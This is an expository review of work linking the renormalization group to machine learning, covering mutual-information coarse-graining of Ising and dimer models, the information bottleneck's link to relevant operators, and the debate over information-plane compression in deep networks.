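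The estimate in step 4 is a proxy. The exact expression contains the logarithm of an average over block configurations, which Koch-Janusz and Ringel replaced with the average of the logarithm. Retraining in step 5 lets the blocking rule change along the flow, whereas a traditional scheme applies one rule throughout.

### Block spins and electric fields

For the two-dimensional Ising model with 2 × 2 blocks and one summary spin per block, training gave the encoder four equal weights, so the network recovered Kadanoff's block spin from samples alone. As a check, Koch-Janusz and Ringel also used four summary spins per block, and each one copied a different original spin.

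They next ran the full procedure on 128 × 128 lattices at temperatures within a few per cent of the critical one, coarse-graining down to 16 × 16. To estimate the temperature after each step, they used the first step, where they knew the temperature, to record how the retained information varied with it. A second estimate based on spin correlations gave similar results. Systems that started above the critical temperature became hotter with each step and those that started below became colder, as RG requires. In the reconstruction flows of Iso and colleagues, the measured temperature had instead moved towards the critical value.

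The flows diverged from a point within 1% of the critical temperature. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also estimated the exponent ν, which describes how the correlation length ξ grows as the temperature T approaches its critical value T_c: ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν). They obtained 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. The error bar is wide, but it rules out the mean-field value of ½. Much more accurate methods for studying this transition had long existed, so the result is mainly a check that the learned rule works over several steps.

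The Ising model is an easy case because its block variables are spins like the originals. In the dimer model, the block variables are very different from the dimers. A dimer covers one edge of the square lattice, and every site must be the end of exactly one dimer. All coverings are equally likely, so the constraint alone produces the correlations. Physicists can translate a covering into a height at each point of a surface, and the slopes of that surface behave like an electric field. This field is the right variable at large scales. A staggered pattern, in which parallel dimers are offset from row to row, corresponds to a uniform field, while the field of a columnar pattern, in which parallel dimers are stacked in line, averages to zero.

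Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave the algorithm 8 × 8 areas and two summary spins. The weights of one summary spin formed a pattern that detects the vertical field, and those of the other detected the sum of the horizontal and vertical fields. The input did not explicitly include heights or fields. As noise, they had also added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled to each other but independent of everything else. The pairs formed a regular and conspicuous pattern, but the encoder's weights on them were zero.

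RBMs trained on the same data with the KL divergence responded instead to the noise pairs when they had few hidden units. This suits a network trained to reproduce the data, since each pair is a simple regularity that appears in every sample. But continuing the RG from those hidden units would discard all the dimers in the first step. When there were more than enough hidden units to cover every pair, the remaining units responded to dimer patterns resembling the columnar ones, whose average field is zero. These filters were orthogonal to those that RSMI found.

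This is better evidence against the 2014 mapping than the one-spin counterexample from Lin and colleagues, because it concerns trained RBMs and a physical model. But Koch-Janusz and Ringel did not fully agree with Lin and colleagues. They thought that Lin's group and the group behind the 2014 mapping had both assumed that unsupervised learning means minimizing the KL divergence or something similar. In their view, a network can learn from unlabelled data with a different objective, and whether the result is RG depends on the objective.

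### A faster estimator

Estimating the mutual information was this algorithm's weak point and limited it to simple systems. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) replaced the three RBMs with two networks that train together. The encoder multiplies the block's variables by a set of weights and converts the result into ±1 values. The "critic" takes a summary h and an environment e and returns a score f(h,e).

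The critic has to recognize which summaries and environments belong together. From a batch of n samples, it receives each environment with its own summary and with the n − 1 summaries from the other samples. The estimate is the average over the batch of

log₂ [ e^(f(hⱼ,eⱼ)) / ((1/n) Σᵢ e^(f(hᵢ,eⱼ))) ].

If summaries carry no information about environments, the critic can't do better than chance and the average is at most zero. If they carry a lot, the critic can score the matching pair far above the others. With any critic, the estimate on average never exceeds the true mutual information, so training the critic to raise it brings it closer to the true value. Training the encoder to raise it produces better summaries. Gökmen and colleagues trained the critic and encoder together.

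Gradient-based training needs outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, but a ±1 spin jumps between two values. Their encoder therefore starts with continuous values, adds a particular kind of random noise, and gradually pushes the values toward ±1 during training. They report that the algorithm is several orders of magnitude faster than its predecessor.

The greater speed let them vary the temperature and buffer width systematically. In the Ising model below the critical temperature, the best summary retained exactly 1 bit however wide the buffer was, because distant parts of an ordered magnet share one binary fact, the direction the magnet points. Above the critical temperature, the retained information fell exponentially as the buffer widened. At the critical temperature, it fell only as a small power of the width, with a fitted exponent of about 0.09. One can therefore identify the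 phase from how the retained information changes with buffer width, without inspecting the weights.

The weights changed with temperature too. For 4 × 4 blocks, they were uniform in the ordered phase and random at high temperature, where there is almost no information to retain. Near the critical temperature they were concentrated on the edge of the block, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel had found the same pattern in 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 blocks. The recovery of Kadanoff's rule therefore depends partly on using 2 × 2 blocks, in which every spin is on the edge. For larger blocks near the transition, the most informative single coarse-grained spin is a vote of the edge spins rather than of the whole block.

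Gökmen and colleagues also studied dimers with an energy that favours parallel neighbours. Below a temperature of about 0.65, these dimers settle into one of four columnar arrangements, and two summary spins retained exactly 2 bits, enough to identify the arrangement. At high temperature, the best filters were again the electric fields. In both regimes, one summary spin retained half as much information as two, and a third added nothing. A practical way to choose the size of the summary is therefore to add variables until the retained information stops growing.

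Errors accumulate when RG repeats an imperfect coarse-graining. In a companion letter, *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) instead widen the buffer and solve the maximization once at the scale of interest. They identify the resulting filters with operators of low scaling dimension.

### Why full retention keeps interactions short

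A good coarse-graining should produce a simple Hamiltonian, without the growing list of couplings that decimation creates in two dimensions. Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that, in an ideal case, maximizing information about the environment helps achieve this, even though the Hamiltonian does not appear in the objective.

In a chain with short-range interactions, blocks can be chosen large enough that only adjacent blocks interact. For any block V, the two neighbouring blocks are the buffer, and everything further away is the environment E, made up of E_L on the left and E_R on the right. If the summary H of V retains all of V's information about E, so that I(H;E) = I(V;E), then by the theorem, the summaries of the blocks on the left are independent of those on the right once H is fixed.

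The proof combines two facts. The encoder uses only V, so the information that V still provides about E once H is known is I(V;E) − I(H;E), which is zero by assumption. All block configurations that share a summary therefore predict the same distribution for the environment:

P(E_L,E_R|H) = P(E_L,E_R|V).

The other fact is locality. Interactions can't jump over the block, so the two sides are independent once V is fixed:

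P(E_L,E_R|V) = P(E_L|V) P(E_R|V).

Together, these show that the two sides are also independent once H is fixed. Coarse-graining each side separately can't make them dependent, which proves the theorem.

Taking the logarithm of the probability gives the Hamiltonian. The product becomes a sum, so no term directly couples the left-hand summaries to the right-hand ones. The calculation sums over the summaries of the buffer blocks, but a coupling between the two buffers across H would normally still have a visible effect on the summaries on either side, unless it cancelled exactly. Since any block could have been the chosen one, the new Hamiltonian, like the old one, couples only adjacent blocks.

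In higher dimensions, Lenggenhager and colleagues replace the single block with a layer of blocks that cuts the lattice in two. They must then also assume that if each block's summary retains everything in its block, the summaries together retain everything in the layer. They call this assumption reasonable for short-range interactions but do not prove it.

They also extended the theorem to chains whose couplings vary randomly from place to place. An encoder that retains everything still does so if only the environment's couplings change. The best rule for a block therefore depends on its neighbourhood, and coarse-graining does not create correlations between the random couplings on the two sides.

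The condition of full retention is hard to meet. In an Ising chain, the environment interacts with a block only through the block's two end spins, so a summary that copies both ends loses none of the block's information about the environment. This reduces a block of ten spins to two, but it doesn't compress a block of two. On the square lattice, the corresponding summary is the block's whole edge, which is 60 of the 256 spins in a 16 × 16 block. A single block spin usually can't satisfy the condition, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where the condition fails.

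### One spin or a vote of two

A small Ising chain example illustrates this, with K = 1, blocks of two spins, and a buffer of one spin on each side. Only the nearest environment spin on each side matters, because more distant spins affect the block only through that spin. Each of these two spins is two sites from the nearer end of the block, and they are five sites apart.

The block's two spins together hold 0.469 bits about the environment. Each spin provides 0.259 bits about the environment spin on its own side, for a total of 0.517, from which we subtract the 0.048 bits that the two environment spins share to avoid counting them twice.

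We can compress the block to one spin by keeping the left-hand spin (decimation) or by taking a majority vote, breaking ties with a coin flip.

| Summary | Chance of agreeing when both environment spins are alike | Chance of agreeing with the left environment spin when they differ | Bits retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spins | – | – | 0.469 |
| Left spin | 0.907 | 0.593 | 0.356 |
| Majority vote | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.347 |

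The two environment spins are alike 63% of the time, and the rules then do equally well. The rules differ only when the environment spins do. In those cases the kept spin still tends to match the environment spin nearer to it, while the vote is no better than a coin flip. No other one-spin summary beats decimation here. Mutual information is a convex function of the encoder, so some deterministic rule attains the maximum, and keeping one spin gives the highest mutual information of the few deterministic rules for two spins.

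Decimation loses about a quarter of the block's information, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Yet it yields an exactly nearest-neighbour model, as the earlier calculation for the chain showed. Retaining all the information is therefore sufficient but not necessary for short-range interactions, as Lenggenhager and colleagues point out.

Majority vote does not give a nearest-neighbour chain. In such a chain, the correlation between second neighbours is the square of the correlation between first neighbours. Decimation gives correlations of 0.580 and 0.336, which satisfy this relation. Majority vote gives 0.591 and 0.343, but the square of 0.591 is 0.349. The difference is small, but it means the new Hamiltonian must contain additional couplings.

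Lenggenhager and colleagues explain the difference by what can still fluctuate once the summaries are fixed. Under decimation, each discarded spin sits between two fixed spins, so it fluctuates independently of the other discarded spins. Under majority vote, both spins in a tied block can flip without changing the block's summary. Such fluctuations can extend over several blocks and couple their summaries.

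In *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, Zhao, Fogler and You (2025) use a network that keeps all the variables but separates them into a coarse-grained part and a remainder. They train it so that the remainder is independent noise, and cite earlier work showing that this principle is equivalent to maximizing RSMI. For a chain of continuous variables with a quadratic energy, they solved the problem exactly and again obtained decimation. The coarse-grained part is every second variable, up to a constant factor, and the remainder is each variable in between minus its best prediction from its two neighbours. In two dimensions, where no exact solution was available, their trained network found a critical point of the expected kind in φ⁴ theory, a continuous relative of the Ising model.

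For encoders between these extremes, the evidence that retaining more information gives a simpler Hamiltonian is numerical. Lenggenhager and colleagues varied the encoder's two weights on a chain with K = 0.1 and computed the new couplings as a series. When the weights were large enough for the summary to depend strongly on the block, the encoders that retained the most information also produced the smallest second-neighbour and four-spin couplings.

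However, a lower RSMI does not always mean a worse coarse-graining. In a block of three spins, keeping the middle spin gives the same Hamiltonian as keeping an end spin, but the RSMI is lower because the middle spin is further from the nearest environment spin. With K = 1 and a one-spin buffer, the RSMI is 0.264 bits for the middle spin and 0.314 bits for an end spin.

### Why the vote wins in two dimensions

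The ranking is reversed on the square lattice. Decimation fails there, while numerical evidence suggests that majority rule has a critical fixed point. RSMI selects majority rule for 2 × 2 blocks. Lenggenhager and colleagues attribute this reversal to the shape of the environment.

In a chain, the environment consists of two separate pieces, and each end of the block mainly carries information about its own side. In the extreme case, the block's two spins are perfect copies of two independent environment spins. Their sum can be −2, 0 or 2 and contains 1.5 bits about the environment. A ±1 summary can't represent all three values, and a majority vote with ties settled by a coin flip retains only half a bit. Keeping one spin retains a full bit about its side and none about the other.

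In two dimensions the environment surrounds the block in one piece. All four spins of a 2 × 2 block respond to the same large-scale fluctuations, so a majority vote averages out their individual noise. If a fluctuation is equally likely to be up or down and each spin independently matches it with probability 0.8, one spin carries 0.28 bits of information about it. The majority of four matches it with probability 0.896 and carries 0.52 bits. Ties are also rarer with four spins than with two.

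Lenggenhager and colleagues tested this with a simplified model in which four spins interact with each other and with a single environment variable that has many possible values. Majority rule retained more information about the environment than decimation at every coupling they tried. A vote of three spins did exactly as well as a vote of four, and a vote of two did no better than one spin. This is because adding a voter to an odd number can change the result only by creating a tie, which a coin flip settles without adding information.

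They also connected the two environment spins of the one-dimensional model to each other, which turns the chain into a ring and the environment into one piece. The gap between the rules shrank considerably, though decimation still did slightly better. A vote over only two spins gains no advantage from averaging out noise.

### Training a network to renormalize

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the network to do RG. They chose the blocks, excluded the buffer, applied the same encoder to every block of the lattice and rewarded information about distant regions. The experiments show that a neural network can find good coarse-grainings under those conditions, but not that a network trained for another purpose will find them.

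Ordinary training objectives differ from RSMI in important ways. A classifier's label may depend on a small detail, such as a cat's whiskers. A language model is trained to predict the token immediately after its input, with no buffer to exclude short-range regularities. Neither objective fixes the region that a hidden unit may summarize.

The method also depends on knowing which variables are far apart. Greenspan and colleagues describe it as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems, where every block can use the same encoder and the lattice defines the distances. On an irregular graph, someone would first have to decide what counts as a buffer.

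RSMI makes the claim about ordinary training testable. One could train a network on an ordinary task, measure how much information its hidden units carry about distant parts of the input, and compare that with the most a summary of the same size could carry. Koch-Janusz and Ringel ran something close to this test when they compared filters on the dimer model, and the RBMs trained in the ordinary way failed it.

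## When the most informative feature is the relevant operator

RSMI picked out block spins in the Ising model and electric fields in the dimer model, the variables a physicist would have chosen. This agreement in two well-understood models could be a coincidence, because nothing in the definitions of relevance in RG and information theory guarantees it. In RG, a perturbation is relevant if it grows under the flow, while in information theory, a feature of one variable is relevant if it helps to predict another chosen variable. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two notions agree for a class of physical systems, in which the feature of a block that best predicts its distant environment is the operator with the lowest scaling dimension.

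### Paying for information

Their argument uses the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000. The task is to find the encoder P(H|V) that minimizes

I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalizes each bit that the summary H keeps about the block V, and the second rewards each bit that H keeps about the relevance variable E. Their relative weight is set by β, which is not an inverse temperature here. RSMI is the limit of this problem as β goes to infinity with the number of possible values of H held fixed.

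By the data-processing inequality, H can't hold more information about E than about V. If β is 1 or less, the reward βI(H;E) therefore never exceeds the penalty I(V;H), and the best encoder ignores the block and outputs noise. The threshold β above which keeping information improves the objective is usually well above 1. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) show in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that this threshold is the inverse of the largest ratio I(H;E)/I(V;H) that any encoder can achieve.

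Suppose that H depends only weakly on some feature of the block, so that it is still almost pure noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the feature and the best prediction of it from E. H then holds ρ² times as much information about E as about the block. Including the feature improves the bottleneck objective once βρ² exceeds 1, so the feature can enter at β = 1/ρ², and the most predictable feature enters first. (For some data, an encoder that depends more strongly on the block improves the objective at a slightly smaller β, so 1/ρ² is an upper bound on the first threshold.) A second feature, uncorrelated with the first, has a smaller ρ and enters at a larger β. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) describes each transition in the sequence as adding a new component, generally a nonlinear one, orthogonal to everything already learned.

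The thresholds can be abrupt in practice. Wu and colleagues trained networks with a bottleneck objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones after randomly flipping 20% of the labels. The networks did no better than guessing below β = 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above it. The correlation between a digit and its noisy label is 0.6, so an encoder that recognized every digit would have a threshold of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Wu and colleagues note that a network of limited capacity behaves as if the labels were noisier, which would raise the threshold.

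### Spins on a cylinder

To find the most predictable feature of a block of spins, Gordon and colleagues consider a long cylinder with a circumference of L sites. One stretch is the block, the next L_B rings are the buffer, and the environment is everything beyond the buffer. Interactions are short-range, so each ring influences only the next one.

The transfer matrix T describes that influence. It has a row for each configuration of one ring and a column for each configuration of the next, and each entry is the Boltzmann weight of the pair. Multiplying T by itself sums over the ring in between, so a buffer of L_B rings contributes T to the power L_B. The eigenvectors of T act as separate channels along the cylinder. The leading one, with eigenvalue λ₀, carries no information about the block. Every further ring weakens channel i by a factor of λᵢ/λ₀ relative to it. After a long buffer only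 the slowest-fading channel matters, and the probability of a block configuration v given an environment e becomes

P(v|e) ≈ P(v) (1 + ε rᵥ rₑ), with ε = (λ₁/λ₀)^(L_B).

Here rᵥ is a single number computed from the ring at the block's edge. It is the entry for that ring's configuration in eigenvector 1 divided by the entry for the same configuration in eigenvector 0. It has mean 0 and variance 1. The number rₑ is the counterpart of rᵥ at the near edge of the environment.

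All the dependence between block and environment now runs through two numbers whose correlation is ε. Inserting this into the equations for the optimal encoder gives

P(h|v) ∝ P(h) exp(β ε² rᵥ ⟨rᵥ⟩ₕ),

where ⟨rᵥ⟩ₕ is the average of rᵥ over the blocks that receive the summary h. The encoder depends on the block only through rᵥ, and the first threshold is at 1/β = ε². Just above it, a ±1 summary leans slightly towards the sign of rᵥ, with a strength that grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. As β goes to infinity it becomes a plain vote on that sign. This also explains why RSMI filters for larger Ising blocks near the transition put their weight on the edge.

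The Ising chain is the simplest cylinder, with a circumference of one site. Its transfer matrix has eigenvalues 2 cosh K and 2 sinh K, whose ratio is tanh K. Here rᵥ is the end spin of the block. With K = 1 and four steps from the block to the environment, ε is 0.336 and the first threshold is at β = 8.8.

So far none of this involves RG. The connection comes from a correspondence that John Cardy worked out in the 1980s. At a critical point, when the circumference is large, each eigenvalue of the transfer matrix belongs to an operator, and

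λᵢ/λ₀ = exp(−2πΔᵢ/L),

where Δᵢ is the operator's scaling dimension (x in the earlier formulas). The slowest-fading channel is the one with the lowest scaling dimension, which is the most relevant operator. The threshold becomes

1/β = exp(−4πΔL_B/L).

In the two-dimensional Ising model, the magnetization has Δ = 1/8 and the energy has Δ = 1. Their factors depend on the buffer as follows:

| Buffer length | Factor for magnetization | Factor for energy | Ratio |
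|---|---|---|---|
| L/4 | 0.675 | 0.043 | 16 |
| L | 0.208 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 60,000 |
| 2L | 0.043 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.6 billion |

With a buffer as long as the circumference, magnetization enters at β = 4.8, while the energy would not enter until β is in the hundreds of thousands. The bottleneck objective contains nothing about scale, so the selection comes from the buffer, which lets through only the correlations that survive over a long distance.

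Widening the buffer makes the surviving feature purer but harder to estimate from a finite number of samples, because the block then holds less information about the environment. To leading order, this information is ε²/(2 ln 2) bits, which is about 0.15 bits for L_B = L and 0.03 bits for L_B = 2L.

### The numerical check

Gordon and colleagues tested the prediction on a critical Ising cylinder three sites around, with a block of two rings, a buffer of nine and an environment of one. The system is small enough to calculate the joint distribution of block and environment exactly. They solved the bottleneck equations iteratively, changing β in small steps. The encoder's output did not depend on the block until β was between 146.33999 and 146.34999, when it began to depend on the magnetization of the edge ring. The value predicted from the eigenvalues was 146.34458.

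This confirms the transfer-matrix part of the argument very precisely. It does not test the link to scaling dimensions, because a ring of three sites is too small. For the same cylinder, the formula with Δ = 1/8 gives a threshold of only 111, while the observed threshold implies Δ = 0.132. The link rests on Cardy's correspondence, which other work had established long before.

### Symmetries

A magnet without an external field is as likely to be in a given configuration as in the one with every spin flipped. A good coarse-graining should preserve this symmetry, and physicists usually build it in by hand. Gordon and colleagues prove that the optimal encoder preserves it automatically between the first and second thresholds, so flipping every spin in the block swaps the two values of the summary. They conjecture that the same holds at larger β.

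The encoder can also distinguish real symmetries from spurious ones. If we write each Ising spin as a product of two auxiliary spins, flipping both members of a pair leaves the product unchanged, so the model gains a spurious symmetry at every site. If an encoder tracks the magnetization, its output is unaffected by these flips but changes when one auxiliary spin is flipped at every site, because that reverses every Ising spin, which is the magnet's actual symmetry.

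The proof requires H to have enough values. Gordon and colleagues give a counterexample in which H has only two. The block has four equally likely states arranged in a circle, and each state rules out one of four environments and leaves the other three equally likely. Grouping the states into two pairs respects the fourfold symmetry as far as two values allow and retains 0.082 bits about the environment. Separating one state from the other three breaks the symmetry but retains more, 0.123 bits. Increasing the number of values until the objective stops improving, which here happens at four, fixes the problem.

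### Beyond the leading operator

A full description of a critical point needs more than its most relevant operator. In *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model*, Oppenheim, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) also looked for less relevant operators in three-dimensional models, where diagonalizing the transfer matrix is very hard. They trained a nonlinear encoder with RSMI, projected out the operator it found, and trained again to find the next. They then measured each operator's scaling dimension separately, from how its correlations changed with system size.

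| Model | Measured | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkin–Teller (two coupled Ising magnets) | 1.24 and 1.22 | 1.236 for both |
| | 1.49 | 1.511 |
| | 2.02 | 2 |
| Ising–Higgs gauge model | 1.24 | 1.222 |
| | 1.54 | 1.502 |
| | 2.20 | 2.222 |

The operators came out in order of scaling dimension, as the theory predicts. The last row, for the gauge model, was controversial. Claudio Bonati, Andrea Pelissetto and Ettore Vicari had argued that this model, which has variables on both the sites and the bonds of a lattice, acquires a continuous rotation symmetry at the point where two of its transitions meet. Such a symmetry implies a conserved current, a vector operator with a scaling dimension of exactly 2. The method found one in the Ashkin–Teller model, which is known to have this symmetry. In the gauge model it found only derivatives of the leading operator, with a scaling dimension of 2.20, so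 Oppenheim and colleagues concluded that the conjecture was wrong.

Bonati, Pelissetto and Vicari (2024), in *Comment on Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs*, replied that the search covered only local operators. In their picture, the current is a non-local function of the gauge variables, so no encoder restricted to a block could find it. That picture depends on a mapping between fields that they call a conjecture, but their point about the method is sound. Oppenheim and colleagues had varied the block and buffer sizes, which guards against missing an operator slightly too big for the block, but not against missing a quantity that has no local expression.

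### When the relevance variable is something else

The equivalence holds because E is the distant environment. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, examine other choices in an exactly solvable case. The input X and the relevance variable Y are jointly Gaussian, and the best summary is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise.

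The statistics of X and Y determine a set of modes, which are weighted combinations of the input variables. If knowing Y leaves a fraction u of a mode's variance unexplained, the mode enters the summary at β = 1/(1 − u). This is the earlier rule, since 1 − u is the squared correlation ρ². Above this threshold, the summary includes the mode with noise that shrinks, relative to the signal, as β grows.

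In Wilson's RG, which removes short wavelengths first, the order of the modes is fixed before the calculation starts. Here Y fixes it. One of Kline and Palmer's examples is a fluctuating field driven by a random source, with the source as the relevance variable. A wave of wavenumber q enters at

β(q) = 1 + (t + q²)/η(q),

where t is a constant and η(q) is the strength of the source at that wavenumber. Take t = 1. If η is 1 at every wavenumber, the uniform mode enters at β = 2 and the mode with q = 2 at β = 6, so long waves come first, as in RG. If η(q) grows as (1 + q²)², the thresholds are 2 and 1.2, and the short wave comes first. Kline and Palmer warn that the reversed case is pathological for a truly continuous field, but a finite set of variables has no such difficulty. They also construct a source for which the modes are not waves at all.

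Lin and colleagues object that RG keeps large-scale quantities because someone decided to predict them. A more exact form of the objection is that maximizing information does not by itself favour large scales. Gordon and colleagues still decide what to predict when they choose the distant environment, although that choice is much less specific than naming the magnetization.

The Gaussian bottleneck shares an important property with RG. Compressing at β₁ and then compressing the result at β₂ is equivalent to a single optimal compression, and the factor b = β/(β − 1) multiplies from step to step, as the change in lattice spacing does in RG. Each step multiplies the unexplained fraction u of every surviving mode by b, and a mode disappears when its u reaches 1. At β = 3, for example, b is 1.5, so one step raises a mode's u from 0.5 to 0.75. The mode now needs β above 4 to survive another step,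 so a second step at β = 3 removes it. Together, the two steps have b = 2.25, which is equivalent to a single compression at β = 1.8, below the mode's original threshold of 2.

The differences from Wilson's RG are substantial:

- Wilson's momentum-shell method removes a mode completely or leaves it alone. The bottleneck blurs modes gradually. That makes it closer to non-perturbative RG, in which an added energy term called a regulator holds back some modes while the calculation sums over others. With a source of constant strength, the bottleneck yields a standard regulator, Litim's, multiplied by u.
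- The bottleneck has a finite number of variables and actually loses some of them. There is no rescaling step to restore the original form of the system, and without one there is no fixed point in the usual sense.
- Gaussian systems have no anomalous exponents, the corrections to simple scaling that make real critical points hard to calculate. The factor b therefore can't do the main job of its counterpart in RG, which is to help define those exponents.

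Another natural choice of relevance variable is the system's own future. In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the theorem in which a time delay replaces the buffer. Just above the first threshold, the encoder depends on the present state only through its slowest-decaying function. The correction from the next-slowest function falls exponentially with the delay and vanishes for systems in equilibrium. In numerical tests, the encoder came to depend on further functions at later thresholds, in order of decay rate.

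One example from Schmitt and colleagues is a particle in a landscape with two deep wells, each split into two shallow ones. With little noise, a four-valued summary of the particle's position retains about 2 bits about its future, enough to identify which shallow well it is in. With more noise, the particle's future soon stops depending on which shallow well it started in, and two values retain almost all the available information, about 1 bit. The proof assumes that the future depends only on the present state, that the statistics are steady, and that the slowest decay rates are clearly separated. Schmitt and colleagues also obtained interpretable variables from satellite footage of the atmosphere and videos of bacterial colonies, for which nobody had verified these assumptions, so the method can be useful where the theorem isn't known to apply.

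### What a dataset would have to provide

Gökmen and colleagues say the link to relevant operators has been proved "at least for critical systems in equilibrium". In data that do not come from a physical model, one can look for properties that correspond to the proof's premises.

Dependence has to be short-range. The part of the data that serves as the buffer must screen the block from the environment, so that once the buffer is known, the block adds nothing to a prediction of the environment. If some variables interact directly across the buffer, the transfer matrix no longer describes how they are related, and the most informative feature may just be one of those variables.

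There must also be a distance that can be increased. The selection in the Ising table comes from repeating the same step many times, which requires successive slices of the data to have the same statistics. The distance needed depends on the gap between the two lowest scaling dimensions. If the Ising model's second operator had dimension 0.225 instead of 1, its factor would still be 28% of the leading one after a buffer of length L, and a summary with several values could easily mix the two. If two operators tie for the lowest dimension, as in the Ashkin–Teller model, the data do not single out either one.

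The system must be near a critical point, or correlations will not extend far enough. The transfer-matrix result holds at any temperature, so there is always a most informative feature, but away from criticality its decay rate is not a scaling dimension. The feature is also hard to detect. In the Ising chain with K = 1, the correlation between spins twenty sites apart is about 0.004, and reliably distinguishing that from zero would take roughly 200,000 independent samples.

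Finally, the data must have a single notion of scale. Kline and Palmer (2023), in *Multi-Relevance*, study mixtures in which a hidden label decides which of two models generates each sample, and each model has its own ordering of modes from fine to coarse. One can analyse the two groups of samples separately if they are far apart, but if they overlap, a standard RG calculation on the mixture finds three relevant parameters, although the two models have four between them. Principal component analysis has the same problem because it ranks directions by their variance, which imposes one ordering on samples that follow two.

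## What a trained layer keeps: information about the input and about the task

In ordinary training, the relevance variable is the label for a classifier or the next token for a language model, rather than the distant environment. How closely a trained layer can resemble an RG step therefore depends on whether a summary that predicts the environment is also useful for the task.

### When the two relevance variables disagree

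The two can disagree completely. Suppose the input is a string of independent fair bits, and the label is the parity of k of them, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Because the bits are independent, every block has zero mutual information with everything outside it, with or without a buffer. Every encoder therefore has zero RSMI, so maximizing it gives no reason to keep anything. The classifier, however, must keep the parity, which is one full bit, and any k − 1 of the k bits reveal nothing about it. With k = 3, for example, if the first two bits are 1 and 0, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the third bit.

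A network can compute parity in steps that look like blocking. For k = 4, one layer can replace two pairs of bits with their parities, and the next can take the parity of those two. Each step halves the number of bits that matter. But a pair's parity carries no information about the rest of the input and, on its own, none about the label, so there would be no reason to pick it under either criterion if each block's summary were chosen separately.

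RSMI can also keep information that is useless for the task. In an ordered magnet, it keeps one bit, the direction in which the magnet points. Suppose the label is whether two particular neighbouring spins agree. Flipping every spin reverses the magnet's direction but leaves the label unchanged, and the flipped configuration is equally likely, so the direction carries no information about the label.

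Most real tasks probably lie between these extremes. An animal's species affects its fur, ears and outline, so a summary of one part of a photograph that predicts the other parts should also help predict the label. What trained layers keep is therefore an empirical question, which researchers first tried to answer by measuring mutual information.

### The information plane

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed describing each layer T by I(X;T), its information about the input X, and I(T;Y), its information about the label Y. A plot of one against the other is called the information plane. By the data-processing inequality, neither quantity can increase from one layer to the next. If I(X;T) fell with depth while I(T;Y) held steady, each layer would be a coarse-graining with the label as its relevance variable.

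Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the proposal on a small network. The input was 12 binary variables, with all 4,096 patterns equally likely. A yes-or-no rule determined the label, which shared 0.99 bits of information with the input. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units used tanh, which maps any number into the range −1 to 1. To estimate the information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. They averaged the results over 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

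Training appeared to have two phases. For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random samples of the data. They believed compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

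They also found that the trained layers lay close to the best trade-off the information bottleneck allows, with a smaller β for deeper layers. They expected the layers to settle near the critical values of β, where the optimal encoder gains or loses a feature. If so, deeper layers would drop features one at a time, starting with those least useful for predicting the label. That would be close to RG with a different relevance variable.

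Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. Information about the input then rose throughout training, with no compression in the ReLU layers. They saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different estimator. Tanh networks also compressed when every update used the whole training set, so randomness in the updates was not the cause.

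Compression also did not go together with good generalization. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks generalized well without compressing. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own experiments, when networks were trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

Later measurements disagreed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network on MNIST. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) reports compression mostly on the training data, and notes that early stopping, a common precaution against overfitting, tends to end training before compression begins. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression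 phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary between layers. These studies used different estimators, which need not agree.

### What the bins measured

If a layer of a deterministic network gives a different output for each input, its output identifies the input, and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that tanh networks have this property for all but a negligible set of weights. In the 4,096-pattern experiment, the correct value was therefore 12 bits in every layer at every stage of training. This holds even for the two-unit layer, because 4,096 points in a plane almost never coincide exactly. For continuous inputs the information is infinite, because one real number can have unlimited digits.

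A layer that identifies the input contains everything the input contains about the label, so the exact mutual information with the label is also the same for every layer. Goldfeld and colleagues showed this by shrinking the bins, which raised the measured curves towards a constant 12 bits.

Saxe and colleagues used a single unit to explain why the binned estimate rises and falls. The unit multiplies a normally distributed input, with mean 0 and variance 1, by a weight w and applies tanh. With 30 bins:

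| Weight w | Where the outputs lie | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | In a few bins near 0 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | Across all the bins | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | Almost all in the two end bins | 1.2 bits |

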